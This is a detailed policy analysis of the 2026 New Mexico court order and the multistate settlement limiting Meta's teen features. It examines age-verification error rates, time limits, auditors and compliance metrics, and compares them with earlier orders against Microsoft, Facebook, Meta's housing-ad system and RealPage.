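The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 and its rules generally require a service to notify parents and get their consent before knowingly collecting personal data from a child under 13. The FTC announced in early 2026 that it would not, in certain cases, enforce the law against companies that collect data to determine a user's age. The judge gave this little weight because the agency could reverse that policy. He concluded that he could not order Meta to ask children for personal data,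 even to check their ages.

Yet he also ordered Meta to request proof of age from users its software predicts are under 13, and to mark their accounts for deletion if they do not verify their age within 30 days. Many of those users will be children, so Meta would apparently be asking for the same data that the judge said he could not make it request. Meta had proposed this step itself, which may be why he saw no problem, but he did not explain why this request was different.

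The judge held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim, because the state was challenging the design of the platforms rather than other people's posts. But he treated Section 230 and the First Amendment as limits on what he could order. Infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations determine how users see those posts, so he feared that an order against them would be unlawful. He was willing to restrict notifications and like counts because they have less to do with the posts. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, describes this as an attempt to "thread the needle".

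As a result, Meta may keep the features that most persuaded the judge of the harm. He found that many young people cannot resist starting to scroll and have great difficulty stopping. Instead of banning the features, he ordered Meta to show teenagers a weekly banner with links to safety information, and to show new teenage users a daily information screen for their first 30 days. The state can edit these materials. They may help some parents, but they are a weak remedy for the difficulty he described.

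The order applies only to Meta and only to accounts in New Mexico. App stores and phone companies could help Meta check ages, but the judge could not give them orders because they were not parties to the case. End-to-end encryption prevents anyone except the sender and the recipient from reading a message, so Meta cannot scan it for signs of grooming. The judge still left encryption on Facebook alone, because few teenagers in New Mexico use Facebook, the order could not reach accounts elsewhere, and encryption protects many people's privacy. He found that WhatsApp had not contributed to the nuisance at all. Meta had already dropped encryption on Instagram, and he ordered the company not to bring it back.

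The judge reasoned that if Meta alone had to impose strict age checks or give up infinite scroll, its users would move to rivals. In 2024, 73% of teenagers in the United States already used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok daily, compared with 50% for Instagram. He also called some of the state's ideas unreasonable in themselves, such as having young users go before a judge to establish their age.

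The judge did not apply this reasoning consistently. The 90-hour limit also binds only Meta, so a teenager who reaches it can open TikTok. The limit threatens Meta's business less than a ban on infinite scroll would because it affects fewer people, but they are the heaviest users, whom the order is most meant to protect.

KANW (2026) reported that Torrez praised the judgment but blamed decades-old laws for limiting what his office could do. In *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing for legislators, the New Mexico Department of Justice asks them to pass a statute requiring age verification. The judge had suggested this, since a statute can cover every platform in the state.

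### How much of the order came from Meta

The judge adopted Meta's own plan for age checks, though he called it "far from ideal or sufficient". Under the plan, Meta will try to build a model within two years that predicts whether a user is under 13. It will also create a portal where schools can report underage accounts and an appeal process for people whose age it gets wrong. If Meta believes that a user is a minor but cannot estimate an exact age, it must treat them as a minor until they verify their age. The judge also wrote that he was "in large measure" adopting Meta's proposals on addictive use, and he singled out its ideas on notifications as compelling.

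Meta's lawyers had argued that the company already had many of the protections the state wanted, and a spokesperson told the press that it had launched 13 safety measures in the past year, according to Bowling. The judge agreed that Meta had made significant improvements during the case, but ordered it not to discontinue or weaken the minimum protections for teenagers during the five-year period without the state's written agreement or the court's permission. Meta therefore can't drop these protections on its own when the publicity fades, the way a buyer of Character.AI might drop that company's voluntary limits.

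This approach spared the judge some difficult technical questions, because Meta can hardly claim that its own plan is impossible. Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta’s New Product Manager* objects that judges are not product designers, but acknowledges that Meta suggested many of the changes. But a defendant is unlikely to propose anything that would burden it much. On age checks, the most important safeguard in the order, the judge ended up with a plan he considered inadequate.

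The ban on weakening protections also doesn't include a measurement of how well they worked in August 2026. If Meta replaced a classifier with one that catches more grooming but misses more nude images, neither side could easily prove whether the overall protection had become weaker. The order protecting song lyrics from Anthropic's models also lacks a baseline measurement.

### Does the order meet its own standard?

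The judge said he had tried to write "objective, identifiable requirements" instead of appointing a monitor. The quiet hours, the time limit and the 48-hour deadline meet this standard. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that many of the terms are more rigid than the risk-based duties in a children's safety bill before Congress. This rigidity is mostly an advantage in a court order because both sides can tell whether Meta has obeyed.

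Other terms are closer to the vague requests the judge rejected. Meta must use "reasonable best efforts" to build the model that identifies children under 13, and it must "strongly" encourage teenagers to end conversations with suspected extortionists.

The target for detecting new abuse images can be read in two ways. Meta must improve its detection rate by "no less than 5%" from a baseline that it reports within 30 days of the order. If the baseline is 40%, a relative improvement of 5% would bring the rate to 42%, while an improvement of five percentage points would bring it to 45%. If the baseline is 96%, Meta could not meet the target under either reading, because it would have to detect more than 100% of the images.

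Meta also needs to know how many images it misses, and the judge did not tell it how to find out. Meta could have people examine a random sample of posts. Or it could count only the images it removed and report the share that its software found before any user complained. That share would rise if users stopped reporting images. Meta also calculates the baseline itself, and a low one would make the target easier to reach.

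The human review of tips at least protects against one bad way of meeting the target. If Meta made its software flag far more images, its staff would have to discard the harmless ones before they reached the police. A better target would state the improvement in percentage points and require someone outside Meta to draw the sample.

### Appeal and compliance

Meta has said it will appeal, but there appears to be no public record that it has filed an appeal. No compliance report appears to be public yet either. Meta must file these reports with the court every June 30 and December 31, with the first due at the end of 2026.

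The five-year period began on August 6, but the judge set no date for introducing most of the measures, as Huamani and Schuettler point out. If Meta appeals and posts a bond, which guarantees payment if it loses, the five-year period pauses until the appeal ends, so a two-year appeal would extend the order from 2031 to 2033. The judge did not say whether Meta must keep its chatbots from flirting with teenagers in the meantime.

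## What did Meta agree to that a judge would not order?

Three weeks after the New Mexico order, Meta settled with most of the other states. It agreed to three things the New Mexico judge had not ordered: an independent auditor, numerical limits on errors in its age checks, and an option for teenagers to see posts in chronological order instead of an algorithm's selection.

The states sued Meta in federal court in October 2023, alleging that it misled the public about the dangers of Facebook and Instagram and illegally collected data from children under 13. Meta denies the allegations. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial in Oakland in August 2026. The trial was due to last through October, but Meta settled in the second week, as Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

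Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on August 26 and entered it as a consent decree, which took effect the next day. Meta counts 52 attorneys general, including Texas's, but the agreement lists 51, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Texas has a separate agreement, as AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains.

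| Subject | What the New Mexico judge ordered | What Meta agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for teenagers | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, not counting messages and long videos |
| Nights | No notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | The same, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. except to messages |
| Teenagers who pass as adults | No numerical limit | Maximum error rates |
| Recommendation algorithm | Nothing on its design | Teenagers may choose a chronological feed |
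| Autoplay | Nothing | Teenagers may turn it off |
| Infinite scroll | Nothing | Nothing |
| Supervision | Meta's own reports twice a year | An independent auditor |
| Romantic chats between minors and chatbots | A ban | No ban, according to New Mexico's attorney general |

### How many teenagers may pass as adults

Within a year, Meta must assess the age of everyone who uses Facebook or Instagram in the settling states and classify them as adults, teenagers or children under 13. It can license a commercial method, such as software that estimates age from a face, or develop its own. The settlement limits the share of teenagers that each method may misclassify as adults.

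| Method and deadline | Ages 13 to 15 | Per million | Ages 16 and 17 | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, August 2027 | 3% | 30,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| Meta's own, August 2027 | 7% | 70,000 | 14% | 140,000 |
| Meta's own, August 2028 | 5% | 50,000 | 10% | 100,000 |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that opposes the settlement, summarizes these limits and gives 3% as the final figure for younger teenagers under Meta's own methods, but the figure in the clause it quotes is 5%. The settlement uses "false positive" for a teenager mistaken for an adult, although for a safeguard meant to detect teenagers this error is a missed detection.

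The limits exclude "method circumvention", so a boy who gets his older brother to sit for the face scan does not count as a miss. The percentages may therefore understate how many teenagers end up with adult accounts. To discourage repeated attempts, Meta must limit a user to three tries at a given method in a day, four in a month and six in two years. If a 17-year-old had an independent 10% chance of passing as an adult on each try, he would have a 47% chance of passing at least once in six tries. The real chance is probably lower, because software tends to repeat its mistakes about the same face. Testers should still measure how many teenagers eventually pass, as well as how many pass on the first try.

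An accredited outside firm must test each method every year, including its accuracy by race, gender and disability. Meta is presumed to have complied if it uses a certified commercial method as the vendor specifies. This presumption doesn't apply if Meta uses its own method, so Meta has a reason to buy a product that other companies also use and test.

The settlement sets no error limit for children under 13. Within a year, Meta must build and test a prototype model for finding them, and then choose its own target for how many of their accounts to remove in the second year. The auditor will tell the states whether that target is reasonable. If Meta misses the target, it must explain why in writing and describe how it will change the model. On this point, the other states got little more than the New Mexico judge was willing to order.

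According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*, the attorneys general also gave up their child-privacy claims over the data that the under-13 model needs. Attorneys general can agree not to sue over such data, but a judge cannot waive the federal privacy law that limited the New Mexico order.

### Adults mistaken for teenagers

The settlement does not limit the share of adults whom Meta may treat as teenagers. Meta only has to offer these adults an appeal that is easy to find, decide it "in a timely manner" and give a reason. The appeal clause sets no deadline in days.

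As a simplified example, suppose a program estimates ages from faces, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, so about two thirds of its estimates are within three years of the person's real age. Meta treats anyone whose estimated age is below a cutoff as a teenager.

| Cutoff | 15-year-olds who pass as adults | 17-year-olds who pass as adults | 20-year-olds treated as teenagers | 25-year-olds treated as teenagers |
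|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16% | 37% | 25% | 1% |
| 21 | 2% | 9% | 63% | 9% |
| 23 | 0.4% | 2% | 84% | 25% |

With a cutoff of 18, the program would fail the settlement's test badly. A cutoff of 21 brings both groups of teenagers within the limits for commercial methods, but the program then treats 63% of 20-year-olds and about 9% of 25-year-olds as teenagers. Meta could raise the cutoff to 23 to be surer of passing next year's test, and it would still comply with the settlement even though a quarter of 25-year-olds would then have teenagers' accounts.

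These percentages are invented, and Meta can reduce both errors by using more evidence. For example, someone who opened a Facebook account 20 years ago is an adult. But once Meta has chosen its evidence, moving the cutoff reduces one error and increases the other, and the settlement penalizes only misses.

Meta has a commercial reason not to raise the cutoff too far, since an adult with a two-hour limit sees fewer advertisements. But a 20-year-old wrongly treated as a teenager may have to show identification to get her full account back, which is a problem if she has none or needs to stay anonymous. The states could have limited this error as well, such as by requiring Meta to treat no more than 5% of users aged 25 or over as teenagers. The yearly tests could have measured both errors.

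The settlement is less clear about people whom Meta has not assessed. After 14 days, it treats new users who have not had an age check as teenagers, whatever age they gave. EFF understands this to mean that adults who decline the check get all the restrictions. But the clause makes an exception for users who say they are adults. They "shall receive the protections" listed in another paragraph, which PPC Land describes as limits on contact from suspected bad actors and on recommended content. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the two-hour limit also applies to them.

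### Limits on time and content

Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce the two-hour daily limit and the overnight block. The daily limit works out to about 60 hours a month, a third less than New Mexico allows, and teenagers cannot save unused hours for the weekend. Only a supervising parent can relax the limit. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day.

The limit doesn't count time spent on messages or on videos of at least 22 minutes. As PPC Land points out, this gives Meta an incentive to move teenagers toward longer videos, where it can keep showing them advertisements. The time limits expire after five years unless Meta's rivals adopt similar ones, while most of the settlement lasts ten years.

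The settlement defines inappropriate content as whatever Meta's Community Standards prohibit on subjects such as nudity, self-harm, gambling and drugs. This saved the states from writing their own speech rules, which a judge might have struck down under the First Amendment. But Meta writes the Community Standards, so it can apparently change the definition by changing them. Meta can hardly use Rule 65(d)'s ban on referring to other documents to challenge wording it accepted, but a judge might hesitate to punish Meta for misreading its own policy.

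EFF worries that the states now have too much power over how Meta applies these policies. An attorney general who opposes abortion could now threaten Meta with a lawsuit for showing teenagers information about abortion medication, and Meta might hide it to avoid the dispute. No state is known to have done this yet, but Meta has used its rules on restricted goods to justify removing such information even without such a threat. It has also applied its nudity rules inconsistently to posts about breast self-exams.

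The settlement also gives Meta more reason to hide content than to show it. Meta must regularly measure how often teenagers see inappropriate material, but it doesn't appear to have to measure how much useful material it hides from them. It must also interrupt repeated exposure to some permitted subjects, including people's accounts of living with mental distress. This could help a teenager who keeps watching bleak videos, but it could also cut off a teenager with a mental illness from people who have recovered from it.

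### The auditor

Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices had until October 26 to choose an auditor together. There appears to be no public announcement of a choice. Meta will pay the auditor, who can question its staff and examine its systems, raw data and internal documents, except legally privileged material.

Each year the auditor must report whether it has found any serious weakness. If it has, Meta must write a plan to correct the weakness and get the auditor's approval. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The auditor's work ends 120 days after the fifth report, so the last few years of the settlement will apparently not be audited.

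Swift (2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers and others consider the auditor a key part of the deal and something New Mexico could not get. But the New Mexico judge objected to a monitor who would set the limits as well as check compliance. The settlement's auditor mostly checks compliance with limits that Meta has already accepted, although it can decide how to measure them if the two sides cannot agree. An order with similarly fixed limits might have resolved his objection.

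The public will see only an executive summary of each report, without confidential material, and the first is unlikely before late 2027. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents therefore won't be able to judge from the data whether the platforms are safe enough for their children. Parents also cannot enforce the settlement, because it creates no new rights for private parties, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use in $18B settlements* (2026).

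The audit does not cover Meta's promise not to make false or misleading statements about how well its safety features for teenagers work. A state can enforce it only if a majority of the committee agrees, and must first give Meta 30 days' notice and a chance to propose a correction.

### Money that depends on rivals

Meta will pay the settling states about $12.2 billion whatever happens. It will pay about $5 billion more only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under similar time limits and age checks, and if those with annual profits above $10 billion also take on comparable payments. The rivals' restrictions can come from a settlement, a law, or voluntary adoption with audits. If these conditions are met, Meta's own limits would tighten to one hour a day on each app, with no access from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and would last ten years instead of five.

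This arrangement addresses one of the New Mexico judge's main worries, that teenagers would leave Meta for its competitors. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the competitors would ever meet the conditions, according to the Daily Journal. The parties replied that states were already suing those companies or working on laws with similar requirements.

EFF objects that the $5 billion rewards states for extending age checks to every major platform, but many states would probably pursue Meta's rivals anyway. The more serious problem is that they now have a financial interest in one set of remedies. If TikTok offered to give up infinite scroll for teenagers but refused a daily limit, a state that accepted might lose its share of the extra money. Under another clause, it would also have to relax Meta's terms if its deal with TikTok was more lenient on time limits, age checks or supervision. The settlement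 therefore discourages states from trying other remedies before anyone knows how well the ones Meta accepted work.

A new social app that becomes popular with teenagers can count as a rival that must also accept the restrictions, but the settlement excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots. A teenager could therefore use up her two hours on Instagram and spend the rest of the evening with a companion chatbot.

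### Too strict or too weak?

Supporters point out how much Meta conceded. The Wisconsin Department of Justice calls the changes "more significant and comprehensive than previously ordered by any court". This claim is fair for the time limits and supervision, but not for chatbots. Mick Tobin of Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that hiding like counts, muting notifications and letting teenagers turn off algorithmic feeds would reduce compulsive use. James Steyer, who runs the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, took the deal as proof that the prospect of large payments works.

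Others think the settlement is too lenient. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features, not the engine* calculates that the yearly payments equal about ten days of Meta's profit, and argues that the terms don't change a business built on holding people's attention. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law says the settlement leaves too much to parents. A parent has to enroll before receiving most of the new information and controls, and the families who most need help may be the least likely to enroll.

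Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, makes a more useful criticism. He wants "effectiveness obligations", which would require Meta to reduce the harm young people experience, as measured independently. The settlement mostly requires Meta to provide features and study them. For example, Meta must assess whether its pauses reduce excessive use. If they don't, it can keep them unchanged as long as it considers changes and documents why it rejected them. A target for reduced use would have been harder to negotiate, but it would have tested whether the pauses worked.

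EFF has nearly the opposite complaint, that the settlement restricts teenagers and exposes everyone to more surveillance. Meta must assess adults' ages too, monitor accounts for signs that their owners are younger than they claimed, and use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to find teenagers' second accounts. It has a "reasonable period", which the settlement does not define, to delete data collected only for age checks. Parents who enroll can see the usernames of everyone who messages their child, which could be dangerous for a teenager seeking help with an abusive father. The Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Fortune (2026), shares the privacy concern but welcomes the added choices for families.

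Both groups of critics have a point, since the settlement increases what Meta knows about its users and leaves infinite scroll in place. Meta has to collect some new data to tell teenagers from adults. But the states could have set a firm deadline for deleting it, and promised not to seek it for other investigations, without weakening the protections for teenagers.

### What remained private

The states' case relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, according to EPIC, a privacy group. The settlement ended the trial less than ten days after it began, before the public could hear most of the evidence. There was no verdict, and the judge made no findings about which features had harmed children. The New Mexico judge, by contrast, explained in detail why he granted some requests and refused others.

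Meta and the states negotiated for more than two years, with technical experts on both sides. To approve their deal, the judge had to find it "fair, reasonable and equitable", but she did not have to decide whether each term was the best available. State attorneys general and Meta's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) makes the legal argument for approval in about two pages. That argument mentions "enhanced age assurance measures" but gives none of the error rates, so it does not explain why one in ten 17-year-olds may pass as an adult, or why the same limit does not protect adults.

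Gonzalez Rogers received the document at 6 a.m. and approved it later that day, which left outside groups almost no time to object. The Daily Journal reports that she worried about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents cannot or will not supervise their accounts. She still called the settlement "an excellent way to resolve these issues" and said she would not prolong such a complicated case "for a tweak".

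Meta also announced that it would set up an independent research foundation and share consenting users' data with it. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the settlement or the judgment, so the states cannot use either document to force Meta to create one. More of Meta's internal documents may come out in the thousands of suits that individuals and school districts are still pursuing, but those plaintiffs generally cannot use the settlement as evidence.

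## How well have earlier orders against technology companies worked?

Courts and regulators have given technology companies detailed orders before, and some are old enough to judge by their results. The table compares four of them.

| | Microsoft, 2002 | Facebook, 2012 and 2019 | Meta's housing ads, 2022 | RealPage, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it specified | Technical information for rivals, and no retaliation | A privacy program | How far an ad's audience may differ from the people eligible to see it | Which rental data the software may use |
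| Who had the expertise | Three software experts with access to the source code | Assessors hired by the company | Meta's engineers, with a consulting firm to check the figures | A court-appointed monitor |
| Measure of compliance | Whether engineers could build software from the documents | A report every two years | The share of ads within set limits | The monitor's checks |
| Time taken | Eight and a half years instead of five | The FTC replaced the first order after about eight years | 18 months from settlement to full targets | Three years of monitoring |
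| What changed | Rivals got usable documents, but Windows stayed dominant | More internal controls, and new alleged breaches | More balanced audiences, but fewer people reached in tests | Too early to tell |

### Microsoft's technical committee

In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, mainly by shutting out Netscape's web browser. An appeals court upheld the core of the case in 2001 but threw out an order to split the company in two. Microsoft then settled with the department and about half the states. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the consent decree in November 2002 and imposed similar terms for the other states.

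The decree barred Microsoft from retaliating against computer makers that promoted rival software. This was fairly easy to enforce, because a computer maker that lost a discount could complain. The requirement that Microsoft license its communications protocols, the rules that a Windows computer and a server follow when they exchange messages, was harder to enforce. It was meant to let other companies build servers that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did.

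To help enforce the decree, the parties set up a technical committee of three software experts. Microsoft chose one, the plaintiffs chose another, and those two chose the third. The committee could read Microsoft's source code and question its engineers, all at Microsoft's expense. But nobody could use its findings as evidence in court, so it mostly had to solve problems by working with the company.

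Microsoft had never written complete protocol documents, so it had to write them before it could hand them over. The first versions had gaps and errors. The committee's engineers tested the documents by trying to build working software from them alone, and reported each problem they found. Problems accumulated faster than Microsoft could fix them, and in 2006 the company began a large-scale rewrite.

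The decree was due to expire in November 2007. Microsoft agreed to keep the protocol terms for two more years, and in January 2008 the judge extended most of the other terms over the company's objection. She reasoned that the terms were supposed to work together and that rivals had gone more than five years without complete protocol documents. She did not intend the extension as a punishment. A later extension kept the decree in force until May 2011.

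By then Microsoft had published tens of thousands of pages of documentation, partly because of a separate European case. It is much less clear that the decree restored competition. Internet Explorer's share of web browsing fell from over 90% to about half, but Firefox and Chrome didn't need the protocol licenses to win those users. Windows still ran on about 90% of personal computers.

The committee's testing method is still worth copying because the committee checked whether the documents were usable, not just whether Microsoft had delivered them. An auditor of a chatbot's parental controls could give ordinary parents the company's instructions and count how many can turn the controls on. In 2025 a federal judge included a technical committee in the remedies against Google's search monopoly.

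### The FTC's orders against Facebook

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. The settlement required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" for 20 years and have an outside firm assess the program every two years, but it set no measurable result for the program to achieve. The assessor mainly checked whether Facebook had the controls it described, and could rely heavily on what Facebook's managers said.

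The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed its users' data to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. The data later turned out to cover up to 87 million people. Evidently, a company could pass these assessments even if no one had checked where its users' data had gone.

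In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and to accept stricter terms. Under the new order, which took effect in April 2020, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter. Staff had to review the privacy risks of new products, and assessors had to do their own testing instead of relying mainly on management's statements.

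Three years later the FTC said this was not enough. According to Courthouse News, the agency alleged that Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off apps that a user had not opened for 90 days, but let some of them keep receiving data until mid-2020. It also alleged that children using Messenger Kids, a messaging app whose contacts parents are supposed to approve, could reach unapproved people in group chats and video calls. The alleged data sharing ended soon after the 2020 order began, so it is weak evidence about whether the stricter terms worked. The FTC had better evidence from the new assessor, who reported gaps in the privacy program.

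The FTC proposed new restrictions on Meta, including a ban on making money from minors' data, without asking Meta to agree. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause* relies on a statute that lets the agency change an order when the facts or the law have changed, or when the public interest requires it. Meta objected, and the agency's lawyers replied in *Complaint Counsel's Reply to Legal Issues* (2024) that the statute does not require a company's consent. The commissioners then agreed in *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* that they had this power.

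Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, a law firm's critique, notes that Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya voted to start the process but questioned whether the ban on using minors' data was closely enough related to the earlier violations. This matters for AI companies too, because a company gains less by settling if an agency can use an old privacy order to impose any new rule it considers to be in the public interest.

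The dispute has lasted more than three years. Yuan and Swift report in *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* (2026) that in April 2026, after a setback in an appeals court, the FTC was still trying to stop Meta from blocking the proceedings. They say the restrictions could also stop Meta from training AI on minors' data. There appears to be no public record of a final decision. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr in a single vote, but it has not managed to tighten its order against Meta, which has the money to fight the change.

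### How Meta balances the audience for a housing ad

The housing settlement set numerical limits, which makes it a closer model for AI systems. It grew out of a 2016 ProPublica report that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude Black users. Facebook promised to fix this, and in 2019 it settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and removed many targeting options. But researchers found that Facebook's software still skewed who saw an ad, even when the advertiser chose a neutral audience. The software predicted who would click, and those predictions differed by race and sex.

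The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination, and settled at the same time. According to the department's page on the case, Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty then available under that law. The sum was trivial for Meta, so the settlement's value depended almost entirely on the changes it required in Meta's conduct.

The main one required Meta to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works:

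1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen an ad on its platforms in the past 30 days.
2. It calculates each group's share of this audience, giving more weight to people who see more ads.
3. Once the ad is running, it calculates each group's share of the impressions, which are the times the ad appears on someone's screen.
4. It adds up the differences between the two sets of shares, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total. The result is the variance.
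5. If the variance is too high, it raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users, so that the ad wins more auctions for the underrepresented group or fewer for the overrepresented one.

For example, if women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 60% of the impressions, men receive 40% instead of 50%. The two differences add up to 20 points, and the variance is half of that, or 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

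Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't ask for their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal codes, sorting people into Black, Hispanic, white and other. It adds random noise to the totals to protect users' privacy. The software that adjusts the bids does not receive anyone's race or sex directly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it used race and sex directly.

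The parties agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, after Meta had built the system, rather than in the original settlement. The targets rose in stages until December. By then, for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race, and at or below 5% for 84.5% by sex and 61.0% by estimated race. The targets for ads with at least 300 impressions were slightly lower.

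Because the targets were set after the system existed, both sides knew what it could do. But a limit on total variance can hide a severe shortfall for a small group. Suppose Black users make up 10% of an ad's eligible audience and none of them see it. If every other group gets at least its share of the impressions, the variance is exactly 10%, so the ad meets the 10% limit. A separate limit on each group's shortfall would have caught this.

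### What the outside reviewer checked

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as reviewer, the Justice Department agreed, and Meta paid Guidehouse. Every four months Meta reported its results and Guidehouse checked them. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) found that Meta had met all its first targets, and *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta had met all the final ones. The table shows the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

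| Share of ads with a variance of | First target | Result, January to April 2023 | Final target | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less by sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5% or less by sex | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% or less by estimated race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5% or less by estimated race | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's own calculations, which started from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse could therefore confirm that Meta had applied the formula correctly, but not that Meta had counted the impressions correctly. Guidehouse might have been able to get more information, because the Justice Department had announced that Meta must provide anything needed to verify compliance, with the court settling disputes.

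Guidehouse tested Meta's methods on invented users whose names and postal codes came from census data. Guidehouse found that the results depended heavily on the probability the software required before assigning someone a race. Meta set this threshold at 50%, and with its method 85.3% of the invented ads met the 10% limit. When Guidehouse raised the threshold to 60% and left out the privacy noise, only 59.5% did.

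Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice because 50% is a common standard. But a technical setting that few people would notice made a difference of about 26 percentage points, and Meta had met its first target for race by only five or six points. An order that sets a maximum error rate for a chatbot's age checks or self-harm classifier also has to specify how that rate is measured.

### What independent researchers found

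Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads and labeled only one ad in each pair as housing. Meta applies the system to any ad with that label, so the other ad ran without it. The ads were actually for things like golf, hair products and universities, because leaving a real housing ad unlabeled would have broken Meta's rules.

The system clearly reduced the variance for race. In all 18 tests that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, including 15 tests where it fell below 5%. For sex, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system, so Meta could probably have met many of its targets for sex without doing much.

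These figures may somewhat overstate how well the system worked. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible audiences, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on, which made those ads likely to look close to the target. But the system clearly changed who saw the ads. The audience for one hair product ad was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

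Meta had announced that it would extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black, and the variance stayed above 10%. The test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the system worked better where Meta had to meet a legal target. A company's promise to apply a safeguard more widely means little unless the company also commits to the same numerical targets.

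With the system on, ads also reached about 10% fewer people for the same budget, and reaching a thousand people cost about 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair ad, the system reduced the gap between the two groups compared by showing the ad less often to both, which Imana and colleagues call "leveling down". A chatbot that wrongly refused one group's questions could close the gap in the same way, by refusing everyone else's questions too. To prevent this, an order could require that no group's access fall below its starting level.

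The settlement permitted this result because its limits apply to impressions, not people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its variance by sex is zero. The targets also count every ad equally, however many people see it. Using data on about 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that a company could exempt the largest 19% of ads, as the target for race allows, which would leave out 79% of all impressions. They did not show that Meta did this, but the settlement didn't require the reviewer to check.

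Meta could apparently have achieved balanced audiences at less cost. Imana and colleagues found that an alternative that splits an ad's budget reached more people in every group, and did so more cheaply, than Meta's system. An order that only sets a result lets the company choose a method that passes the cost on to its customers. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) suggests that platforms instead ask users which ads about economic opportunities they want, rather than predicting what is relevant to them.

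### When oversight was due to end

The settlement and the court's oversight of it were due to end on June 27, 2026. There appears to be no public announcement of what happened then. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the latest covering May to August 2024. If the reviews continued every four months, about five more reports should exist.

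The public has no evidence about the last 22 months of the settlement and cannot tell whether Meta still uses the system for housing ads. The weaker results for job and credit ads are a reason to worry, because they show how the system performed without binding targets. A better settlement would have required a public final report and continued testing for a year or two after the limits expired.

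### RealPage and the age of data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. ProPublica reported in 2022 that the software was helping landlords set rents in a way that legal experts said could lead to cartel-like behavior. The Justice Department and several states later sued, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential information and avoid competing on price. RealPage settled in November 2025 and accepted three years of monitoring, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price* (2025). A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026).

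This settlement restricts the algorithm's inputs rather than its outputs. According to the Justice Department (2025), the software generally may not use nonpublic data from competing properties when it recommends a rent for a particular apartment. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease that is still in effect. It therefore can't train on data from a two-year lease signed 13 months ago, even though the data are old enough.

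Other terms address ways RealPage could get around the data rules. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists a ban on models that estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state, so RealPage cannot use pooled data to learn how the Dallas market differs from the rest of Texas. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned prices between competitors, and it must stop surveying landlords for confidential information.

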